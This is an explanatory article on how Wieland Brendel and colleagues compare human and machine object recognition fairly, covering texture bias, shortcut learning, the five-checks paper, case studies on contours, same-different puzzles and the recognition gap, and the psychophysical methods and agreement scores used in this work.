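# Wieland Brendel on comparing human and machine vision fairly

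## Why equal accuracy does not mean equal vision

Researchers compare human and machine vision by giving people and artificial neural networks the same visual task, most often naming the object in a picture, and testing whether they do it in a similar way. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers on example images, usually labelled, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Wieland Brendel, who leads the Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, has worked with colleagues on how to make such comparisons fair and how much can be concluded from them.

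The obvious way to compare human and machine vision is by accuracy, the share of pictures that an observer names correctly. For years the standard test was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks had overtaken people on it some years before 2021, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues noted in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). But Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann pointed out in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that two observers can earn the same score by quite different methods, and that this problem is most pressing when both score near the maximum, as people and networks do on ordinary photographs. When both make so few errors, differences between them are hard to detect.

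Most of the older networks are convolutional networks (CNNs). A CNN passes small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Each later layer filters the responses of the layer before it, so units nearer the output depend on larger regions of the image. A vision transformer, a newer design, splits the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. Both kinds are normally feed-forward, meaning that signals run once from input to output. In the brain, later stages of visual processing also send signals back to earlier ones (feedback).

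Two studies that Brendel co-authored in 2018 and 2019 gave reasons to doubt the usual mid-2010s account of how CNNs recognize objects. In that account, a CNN combines edges into parts such as wheels and windows, then combines those parts into a car, roughly as one might suppose a person does.

### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Matthias Bethge, whose Tübingen group he had joined as a postdoctoral researcher, asked how well a network could do on ImageNet without combining information across the whole image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), they took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. This limits how far information spreads sideways between layers, so each unit at the top depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an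 image 224 pixels wide. The network, which they called a BagNet, computes a score for every class from each patch, averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average, regardless of where the patches lie in the image.

A BagNet using 33-pixel patches, each about two per cent of the image, had the correct label among its five best guesses for 87.6% of test photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, level with AlexNet, the CNN whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the deep learning boom. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. For the tench, a large fish, the patches that carried the most weight often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because photographs of tench tend to show someone holding up the fish as a trophy.

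So ImageNet does not require a grasp of overall shape. Whether ordinary CNNs do without it is a separate question, and here the evidence is more mixed. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local patterns and destroys their arrangement. VGG-16, another widely used CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, on pictures that the authors describe as much harder for people, though they give no human score. They also checked whether distant parts of an image interact. Write $\ell(x)$ for a network's score for some class on image $x$, and $\delta_i$ for the change that masks patch $i$. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches together costs exactly the sum of what masking each one alone costs:

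$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\Big)$$

Five loose wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for a "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. VGG-16 came close to following this rule for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks such as ResNet-50 departed from it further, and the scrambling algorithm does not work on them. The claim that CNNs are essentially bags of local features is strongest for VGG-16 and weaker for deeper networks.

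### Shape against texture

A cat's fur and outline normally both indicate a cat, so an ordinary photograph cannot show which one an observer uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, with Brendel as one of three joint senior authors, first removed the texture. CNNs did far worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. The researchers recognised that this proved little, because such pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD) for an ImageNet network. The correct label is still clear, but the statistics of the image differ from anything in training, and the network may have failed for that reason alone.

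They therefore made pictures in which the two cues conflict. A style transfer algorithm repainted a photograph of one object with the surface of another, giving, for instance, a cat with elephant skin. They produced 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories from 160 object photographs and 48 textures, all of which the four CNNs under test had classified correctly. Ten people then classified the images in psychophysical trials. In each trial, a person saw a fixation square, then the image for a fraction of a second, then a noise pattern meant to cut feedback processing short, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper gives the exposure as 300 milliseconds in the main text and 200 in the appendix, where the trial's total length fits the shorter figure.) The instructions favoured neither cue and told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

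When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. The same team then retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. The retrained network chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. ResNet-50 had preferred texture because texture was sufficient to classify its original training images, not because its architecture required it.

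The result became famous, but the word "texture" caused some confusion. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who had no part in the study, told Quanta Magazine in 2019. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture half of each conflict image also carried colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread it over the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which could nudge anyone in doubt towards shape.

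Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each observer kept. They smoothed the image to weaken texture, and cut it into a grid of tiles and shuffled them to weaken shape. Twenty people took part.

| Observer | Accuracy on original images | Kept after smoothing | Kept after 3×3 shuffle | Kept after 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
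| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, came closest to people. The conclusion about texture looks less secure than the paper's title suggests. By the paper's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture signal in place, whereas the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal, so the treatments behind the 79.5% and the 27.6% were not equally severe. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, since the 2018 paper explicitly allowed a texture to contain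 small local shapes, as in a picture of many bottles side by side.

The table, though, is better evidence about equal accuracy than the experiment it was used to criticise. On the original photographs, a person and a basic ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The match is partly by design, because the authors chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with confidence. When the tiles are shuffled, the person keeps three quarters of their original accuracy, while the network keeps little more than a quarter.

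Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticize the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They note that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The figures of 95.9% and 22.1% therefore measure the balance between two cues but don't measure how well the observer could use either. Many of the cues were also hard to make out. When Kim and colleagues had people name the textures in the conflict images, agreement between them was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

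Work on newer models gives mixed results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks rely on texture in its own conflict test, but that networks whose training included language shift markedly towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several recent transformers retain information separating an object from its background even when textures are randomised. The claim that networks see texture while people see shape was a fair summary of four CNNs in 2018, but it describes current models poorly.

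### Shortcuts

The fingers that identified the tench are an example of a shortcut, a cue that solves a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), on which Brendel was again a joint senior author, explains why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part. Any accidental regularity in the training images is then also present in the test images, so relying on it does not lower a network's score. Only OOD images, in which the regularity no longer holds, can expose the shortcut.

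"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position would each be enough to classify a random test split perfectly. The network had learned position, and its performance dropped to guessing when the objects were moved. Real networks have failed in the same way. One that recognised cows well failed on cows away from grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

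Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story that one of them heard from a colleague, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint. Cases like this led comparative psychologists to a rule of caution known as Morgan's Canon. Geirhos and colleagues adapt it for machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. A BagNet is useful for applying the rule because small patches are enough to solve any test it passes.

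Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the tester's purpose. Fur is a real property of cats, and a program that uses it to sort holiday photographs is not making a mistake. Relying on fur is a problem only if the program is meant to explain how people recognise cats, or if it has to recognise cats in drawings.

### Brendel's part, and two reasons to compare

Brendel studied physics at Regensburg and received his doctorate in computational neuroscience from the École normale supérieure in Paris in 2014, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. After working in Bethge's group, he began leading a research group on robust machine learning in 2020, moved to the Max Planck Institute in May 2022 and has been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute since September 2023. The Brendel Lab says it aims to build machine vision systems that "see and understand the world like humans", and it names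 shortcut learning as the core reason current networks fall short.

Most of this work on fair comparison is in two papers, and Brendel was a joint senior author of both. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Journal of Vision* in 2021) sets out five checks on the design of a comparison. Brendel was one of four people who first thought of combining the three separate projects behind it, and he helped supervise two of its three case studies. *Partial success*, also from 2021, tested people and 52 models on the same out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Its author statement credits the project idea to Robert Geirhos and Brendel.

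The abstract of *Partial success* gives two reasons for wanting machines to match people: using them "in the wild" and obtaining better computational models of human visual perception. For practical use, human performance is mainly a benchmark. If people can still name the object in a noisy photograph, the photograph contains enough information to identify it, and a reliable machine should be able to do so too. The machine doesn't need to share human mistakes, and in medicine, as the shortcut paper remarks, the goal may be to do better than people. A model of human vision, however, should fail on the pictures where people fail, so a network that names everything correctly is a bad model of human vision.

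The 2018 study suggested that the two aims might go together, since training on stylised images made ResNet-50 both more inclined to use shape and more robust to most kinds of image distortion. But Burgert and colleagues cite later evidence that stylised training may help for reasons unrelated to shape, and that neither a preference for shape nor one for texture reliably predicts how well a network copes with new conditions. In their own tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much of their accuracy when the researchers smoothed away texture, which is unsurprising because fields and housing estates differ largely in surface pattern. Such a network could be very useful to a mapmaker but of almost no use to a psychologist studying how people recognise objects.

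## Designing the comparison so that it supports its conclusion

Pictures that a person and a network label differently are easy to find, but the disagreement is much harder to explain because the two differ in almost everything, including their hardware, past experience and viewing time. Funke and colleagues wrote their five checks for researchers who want to draw conclusions about mechanisms, or how an observer arrives at an answer.

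1. Isolate the property of interest. A study of feedback should ideally compare two systems that differ in feedback and in nothing else. Nobody can do this with a brain, but researchers can build a network in which one property is extreme, as Brendel and Bethge did with the BagNet.
2. Align the conditions. Images, instructions and procedures should be as similar as possible, and a study should state openly where they are not. A flash of 100 milliseconds, for instance, has no direct equivalent for a network that handles each image in a single pass.
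3. Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms. A mechanism may be enough to solve a task without being the only one that can, or the one that people use. One group trained a network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to turn. People need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion. The network had neither, so it must have produced the effect in some other way.
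4. Test whether the mechanism generalises. Training on stylised images made networks more robust to several kinds of distortion, but Funke and colleagues doubt that it would help against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them.
5. Resist human bias. People readily see fear or aggression in Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that follow a few fixed rules. In the same way, researchers may assume that a network which solves a task has solved it as a person would.

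The paper applies these checks in three case studies. Two re-examine earlier claims that networks lack something people have, and the other began as a search for such a gap.

### Closed contours

A 2018 abstract from the group, *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, suggests that people may still do the task better than machines. People are thought to judge whether a line forms a closed figure by linking its pieces across the whole picture, which psychologists call contour integration. CNNs seemed to rely mainly on local information, so the task ought to be hard for them.

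Each picture was 256 pixels wide and contained one main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. The outline was surrounded by 10 to 25 "flankers", stray lines of one or two segments. The researchers generated the pictures in pairs that were almost identical except for the gap, so that little else could reveal the answer. Nineteen people saw two pictures one after the other for 100 milliseconds each and reported which one held the closed outline. They were right 88.39% of the time. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 14,000 contour pictures was right 99.95% of the time.

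These two scores show only that people and the network can both do the task, and Funke and colleagues use them for nothing more. The scores don't show that the network is better at it, because the conditions differed. People had a tenth of a second per picture and a short practice session, while the network had no time limit and thousands of examples. People also chose between two pictures, which is usually easier than judging one alone.

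The researchers tested whether the network had learned what a closed outline is by showing it 15 altered versions of the pictures without further training. For each version they refitted the threshold at which the network's answer switches between "open" and "closed", so that a shifted cut-off alone could not cause a failure. Accuracy stayed high for moderately sized curved outlines, for outlines with more segments and for pictures without flankers. It fell to about chance when the lines changed in width or colour, which suggests that the network had not learned a general concept of a closed outline. People scored 90.52% with white lines in place of black ones. This is the only altered version for which the paper reports human scores, so the claim that people would cope with the others is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

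A BagNet-33, which uses only local evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, reached almost 90%. The researchers used its patch scores to find which patches had determined its answers. Often, these patches contained a short line with a loose end. Every flanker segment was about as long as a patch is wide, or longer, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to the main outline, and the outline had to be open. Where no patch contained such an end, "closed" was the better guess. The researchers had taken care to remove statistical cues but missed this one because a person looking at the pictures would never think of using it.

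This does not show that ResNet-50 used the same cue. In one of the altered versions, the flankers had one long and one short arm, so short lines with loose ends also appeared in pictures with a closed outline. The BagNet failed on these pictures and ResNet-50 did well, which suggests that ResNet-50 relied on something else.

In *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, an earlier account of the same three cases, Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019) stated that ResNet-50 "did not learn this concept". The 2021 paper is rightly more cautious. A network might be able to link the pieces of an outline but fail to detect them when they are white or thick. The 15 tests show that the network differs from people, but not whether the difference lies in detecting the pieces or in linking them.

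### Same–different puzzles

The 2011 Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) consists of 23 puzzles made of simple black outlines. In each puzzle, an observer works out from examples the rule that divides the pictures into two classes. Some rules concern position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Others concern sameness, such as whether two shapes are identical.

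In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs with two to six convolutional layers on every puzzle. The networks learned many of the position rules but did uniformly worse on the sameness rules. On the hardest puzzle, which people grasp after about six examples, the best network was barely above chance after a million examples.

To rule out the effect of differences between the pictures, the three researchers then used the same images for both kinds of question. A network had to report either whether two small patterns lay side by side or one above the other, or whether they were identical. It learned the first rule at once. When it had to judge sameness, more than half of the training runs never got above chance once the image was larger than 60 pixels across, although making the patterns larger did no harm. The researchers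 suggest that the network learns filters that subtract one region of the image from another. Each filter works for one arrangement of the two patterns, and a larger image allows far more arrangements. The network would then be storing arrangements without learning the rule.

In a longer paper the same year, with Kim as first author, the team found that the difficulty disappeared when a network received the two shapes in separate channels, as if attention had already separated them. They concluded that feedback processes such as attention and perceptual grouping are probably important for abstract visual reasoning. Others went further and cited the work as showing that feed-forward networks cannot learn sameness at all.

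Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on each puzzle with 28,000 pictures. Its accuracy exceeded 90% on all 23. Their experiment changed several things at once, since ResNet-50 is much deeper than the earlier networks and had already seen over a million photographs. When they started from random weights, accuracy on the sameness puzzles dropped noticeably. By their own first check, then, they can't tell from the result which change mattered. The result still refutes the claim that feedback is necessary, at least for these puzzles, because that takes only one successful feed-forward network.

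The weaker claim that feed-forward networks learn sameness less efficiently than people do could still hold. When trained on only 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 again did worse on sameness than on position. Funke and colleagues reply that adults have a lifetime of visual experience before they see the puzzles. A human visual system that had to learn the puzzles from scratch might show the same lag, but nobody can run that experiment. They add that a difference in learning speed need not come from feedback, since changing a network's depth or training method can also greatly alter how fast it learns.

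The argument is enough to reject comparisons with adults, such as the observation in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) that people show no clear difference between the two groups of puzzles, but it is less convincing against comparisons with animals. Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned sameness from a single example. The ducklings had no lifetime of visual experience, though evolution may have made up for that.

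Two further studies suggest that feedback and attention still matter in some way. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the computational demands underlying visual reasoning*, found that ResNet-50 needed 500 pictures to learn some puzzles and 120,000 for one of the hardest, and that adding an attention module reduced the number required. This shows that attention is useful for learning, but not that it is necessary. An attention module also differs from feedback, since signals can pass through it in a single forward sweep. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* found that people's brain activity differed between sameness and position tasks, and interprets this as a sign of recurrent processing. This evidence is more relevant because it comes from people, and a network's score can't establish whether people use feedback.

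#### Does the network know what "same" means?

The most serious reply concerns the fourth check. Funke and colleagues tested their network on pictures unlike its training set in the contour study but not in the same–different study, though they warned that the same–different result might not carry over to other data. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, ran that test in the same–different case. They trained ResNets on the SVRT puzzle with two shapes, then tested them on nine new kinds of picture that followed the same rule, including polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines and arrows.

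Their score was the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance is 0.5, and they call anything up to 0.7 poor. ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the original kind and did well on polygons, which look much like the originals. It was poor on filled shapes, random colours and arrows. Training on a wider range of pictures helped, but not reliably. Even after training on all ten kinds, the networks were poor on three of four further kinds, mostly because they classified different shapes as the same. On those same pictures they identified the object further to the right almost perfectly, so they could process the new shapes but failed to compare them.

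Puebla and Bowers concluded that current deep CNNs cannot learn sameness and that doing so may require some sort of symbolic machinery. In Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), Funke agreed that the networks were not generalising the concept, but she advised great care before claiming that deep CNNs in general cannot learn it.

Later work supports her claim. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks on pairs of squiggles and tested them on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. A vision transformer that started from CLIP's weights averaged 97.8% accuracy on these other images, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP averaged 83.9%. Networks that started from random weights never got above chance, even on new squiggles. The training images also mattered, since the same transformer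 scored exactly 50% on squiggles when trained on photographs.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small CNNs that had failed in 2018 and changed only the training algorithm. Suppose each kind of shape $t$ has its own error $L_t$. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total error small. Meta-learning looks for weights that make the error small after one further learning step of size $\alpha$ on the kind of shape in question:

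$$\text{ordinary: }\min_\theta \sum_t L_t(\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{meta-learning: }\min_\theta \sum_t L_t\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_t(\theta)\big)$$

The second formula favours a starting point that makes every version of the task easy to learn, and so favours whatever the versions have in common. With ordinary training, the small networks were mostly at chance. With meta-learning on the same pictures, a six-layer network reached about 95% on most kinds of shape it had not seen in training. It did less well, but still better than chance, on arrows, scrambled shapes and the "lines" set. As the paper describes it, the network gets a handful of labelled examples of each kind before it answers, which the networks of Puebla and Bowers did not, so the two tests are not quite equal. Even so, this is the cleanest experiment in the dispute, because the architecture and the data stayed fixed and changing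 the training method was enough to make the network succeed.

Large current models also no longer make the simple errors. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with a common pattern, such as small–large–small. The models then chose between a picture with the same pattern in new objects and one with the old objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same pattern every time, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32% of trials. The test measures what a model prefers, which can differ from what it is able to do. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same pattern in 83% of trials.

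### The recognition gap

People suddenly stop recognising the object in a photograph once it has been cropped or its resolution lowered far enough. Ullman and colleagues measured this drop in 2016. According to Funke and colleagues, Ullman's team looked for the smallest crop that at least half of their participants could still name, then reduced it slightly further. If 90% of people name the first crop and 20% the second, the "recognition gap" is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues inferred that human vision uses features and processes critical for recognition that the algorithms lack.

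But the crops were the ones at which human recognition breaks down, and there was no reason to expect a machine's recognition to break down at the same ones. Funke and colleagues therefore selected new crops using a machine's predictions. They started with a whole image and cut it down or blurred it in steps of 20%. At each step they kept the version to which BagNet-33 gave the highest probability of the correct class, and they stopped when every further reduction took that probability below one half. On the photographs from the 2016 study, the average gap was 0.99. The 2019 version of the experiment, which used a network based on VGG, had also found a strong drop.

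Funke and colleagues call their machine values similar to the human ones, but the two measure different things. The human figure is the share of people who recognise the object, and the machine figure is the probability that one network assigns to its answer. If ten people each lost the object abruptly but at slightly different crop sizes, the share who recognise it would still decline gradually. The human gap of 0.71 therefore also reflects how closely people agree with one another, which a single network's gap cannot. The paper notes that networks also tend to be overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a gap near 0.99 is almost what one would expect once a network's probability crosses one half. A closer match to the human measure would be the share of many different networks that name each crop correctly.

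The comparison has other mismatches. Only three of the nine usable photographs gave a result, because the network did not reliably recognise the other six even when whole. A second test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs also produced a large gap, for the roughly 60% that the network recognised. Ullman and colleagues averaged only over crops that more than 65% of people could name and reductions that fewer than 20% could, so their human gap could not have been below 0.45. Funke and colleagues erred towards a smaller gap, because they compared each crop with its best reduction, whereas the original study had used the worst.

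The case against the 2016 inference does not depend on the 0.99. Srivastava and colleagues had reported in 2019 that people show the small gap when a machine chooses the crops. By the 2016 reasoning, people would then lack features critical for recognition, which nobody would conclude. The more modest half of the original claim survives, that people and these networks depend on different details when very little of the picture is left.

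### Performance and competence

These cases illustrate the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a system does in a particular test, and competence, which is what it knows or can do. Funke and colleagues cite his 2020 paper for the point that two systems with similar competence may perform differently, for instance because one has less memory or has to answer in a different way.

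One remedy is to use a more sensitive measure of response. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point to patients with damage to the visual cortex who cannot say what is in front of them but can choose correctly between "horizontal" and "vertical" when pressed. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that a speech recogniser still recognised them but none of their listeners could write them down, and had called the commands unintelligible to people. Lepori and Firestone made similar clips and gave people easier tasks. Listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and answer simple sums. The apparent gap between human and machine arose partly because listeners had been asked for a transcript. These results show that people get some of the information, but not that they hear the commands as clearly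 as the machine detects them.

The same reasoning applies to machines, though Lepori and Firestone leave that question open. Refitting the threshold in the contour study helped in this way because it gave the network credit for any difference it registered between open and closed outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues went further. They left CLIP's vision transformer unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representation of each picture. The classifier told "same" from "different" in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of object, so much of the necessary information was present before the network had any training on the task.

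Firestone himself was less cautious about CNNs. According to Nautilus, he and Puebla took the failures of 2021 as evidence that CNNs lack a basic reasoning ability that neither more data nor better training could supply. Four years later, Gupta and colleagues largely overcame those failures by changing only how the networks were trained.

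## Collecting matched data and scoring agreement

For *Partial success*, Geirhos and colleagues had to align the conditions for people and networks on a much larger scale than in the three case studies. They assembled 17 OOD datasets, with 85,120 psychophysical trials from 90 people. Five of the datasets each use a single manipulation: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve contain photographs degraded in various ways, mostly in graded steps, such as increasing noise or blur.

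Both totals are sums over the datasets, so anyone who took part in two experiments counts twice. They include 16,000 trials from three experiments with ten observers each, which the team reused from the 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues.

### The laboratory procedure

Each person sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a calibrated monitor on which the picture was about 5.6 cm wide. Before the experiment, they took an eye test, named the 16 possible answers and did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep after each mistake. During the experiment, their only feedback was their overall score after every 80 trials, so they could not learn from the correct answers. They earned €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

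Only four to ten people took part in each experiment, but each did between 160 and 1,280 trials. Geirhos and colleagues preferred this to recruiting many people online because they could control the timing to the millisecond, the viewing distance and the screen in a laboratory. A low-contrast picture might be invisible on a poorly adjusted laptop. However, four people are too few to show how much people in general differ.

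Everyone in an experiment saw the same images. The twelve datasets of degraded images came from an earlier study by Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which had shown different images to different people. That was enough to measure accuracy but not to tell whether two observers fail on the same image, so the team reran the experiments. They also cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels, the networks' input size.

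Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed, as in the texture study, by a noise mask to limit feedback, which standard networks lack.

People answered by choosing one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane, since few of them could name a hundred breeds of dog. A network trained on ImageNet, however, gives a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The researchers could have retrained the last layer of every network to give 16 answers, but retraining involves choices that might favour some networks over others. In one small network, ShuffleNet, the last layer holds more than half of all the adjustable numbers. They therefore left the networks unchanged and averaged the probabilities of the $n_k$ ImageNet classes that belong to category $k$:

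$$\text{score}(k)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}P(c\mid \text{image})$$

The network's answer is the category with the highest score. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues originally described adding the probabilities, which favours categories with many classes. If a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.4% and each of five kinds of cat 6%, dog has the higher sum (40% to 30%) but cat has the higher average (6% to 0.4%). Averaging is the correct rule when all 16 categories are equally likely, as they were in the experiment.

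Geirhos and colleagues left the easiest level of each degraded dataset, such as full contrast, out of the final scores because it is not OOD. They also left out the 20 levels at which people averaged less than 20% correct (guessing gives about 6%), because comparing error patterns is pointless when people cannot see what is in the picture.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same data and found people significantly above chance in all but 11 of 65 distorted conditions. The rule therefore also discarded some levels at which people still recognised a few objects. The loss is probably small, because measures of agreement are unreliable when observers are nearly always wrong.

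The team released the images, the human responses and the code as a Python toolbox called modelvshuman. Anyone with a new network can use it to run the same comparison without testing people again.

### Are 200 milliseconds enough?

The most obvious objection to this procedure is that the time limit puts people at a disadvantage. If a network names more pictures correctly than someone who saw each one for a fifth of a second, the person may just have needed more time.

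Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might do better with more time. They wanted to compare feed-forward networks with the part of human vision that most resembles them, the rapid recognition within a single glance. Their claim that the best models match or exceed people is explicitly about "human feedforward performance" and does not cover people who can look for as long as they like.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much extra viewing time helps. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and in unusual poses, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a mask. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

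| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people beat the five vision networks by more than 30 percentage points on unusual poses, but with only 40 milliseconds their lead almost disappeared. The gap was this large partly because the researchers had selected nearly half of the unusual poses for having fooled another network. On the remaining poses, the five networks averaged 80%, still far below people. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, nearly matched people who had unlimited time, so even in 2024 not all models had this weakness.

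The objection therefore holds for accuracy, at least on this task. A short exposure understates how accurate people can be, but people who had 150 milliseconds still outscored the vision networks by 21 points.

The study also casts doubt on whether 200 milliseconds is short enough for its purpose. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that visual processing is mainly feed-forward for only about the first 80 milliseconds, and they suggest that feedback may explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. If so, the people in the 2021 experiments had some help from feedback too. But people may simply need more time to gather evidence from the picture, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

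Even with more time, people do not always outperform models. In *LAION-C*, a study Brendel co-authored, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people 2.5 seconds per picture on six new kinds of distortion. Across 11,400 trials, the best models still matched or beat the best people. Because the study used different models and pictures, it does not show how people would have done on the 2021 datasets with more time.

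Short exposures also have a practical benefit for comparing errors. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), again including Brendel, point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that people make fewer mistakes when they look for longer. More of the remaining mistakes then come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand, which reveal little about vision.

### Three scores

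Geirhos and colleagues use three scores to compare each model with each person separately at every level of every dataset, and then average the results.

*Accuracy difference* is the square of the gap between human and model accuracy. If a person is right 70% of the time and a model 95%, the accuracy difference is $0.25^2=0.0625$. Because of the squaring, a model ten points better than people gets the same score as one ten points worse.

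*Observed consistency* is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. It is hard to interpret alone because any two accurate observers will agree on most images. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they have no errors in common.

*Error consistency* corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy*, adapting Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960 that social scientists use to compare people's ratings. If the two accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the observers' errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share $a_1a_2$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Kappa is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most that there could be:

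$$\text{expected}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\qquad\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

Suppose two observers each name 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 images and both be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is $(0.76-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.25$. In that case, 8 of the 20 images each observer misses are the same, compared with 4 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they missed the same 20 images and −0.25 if they had no errors in common.

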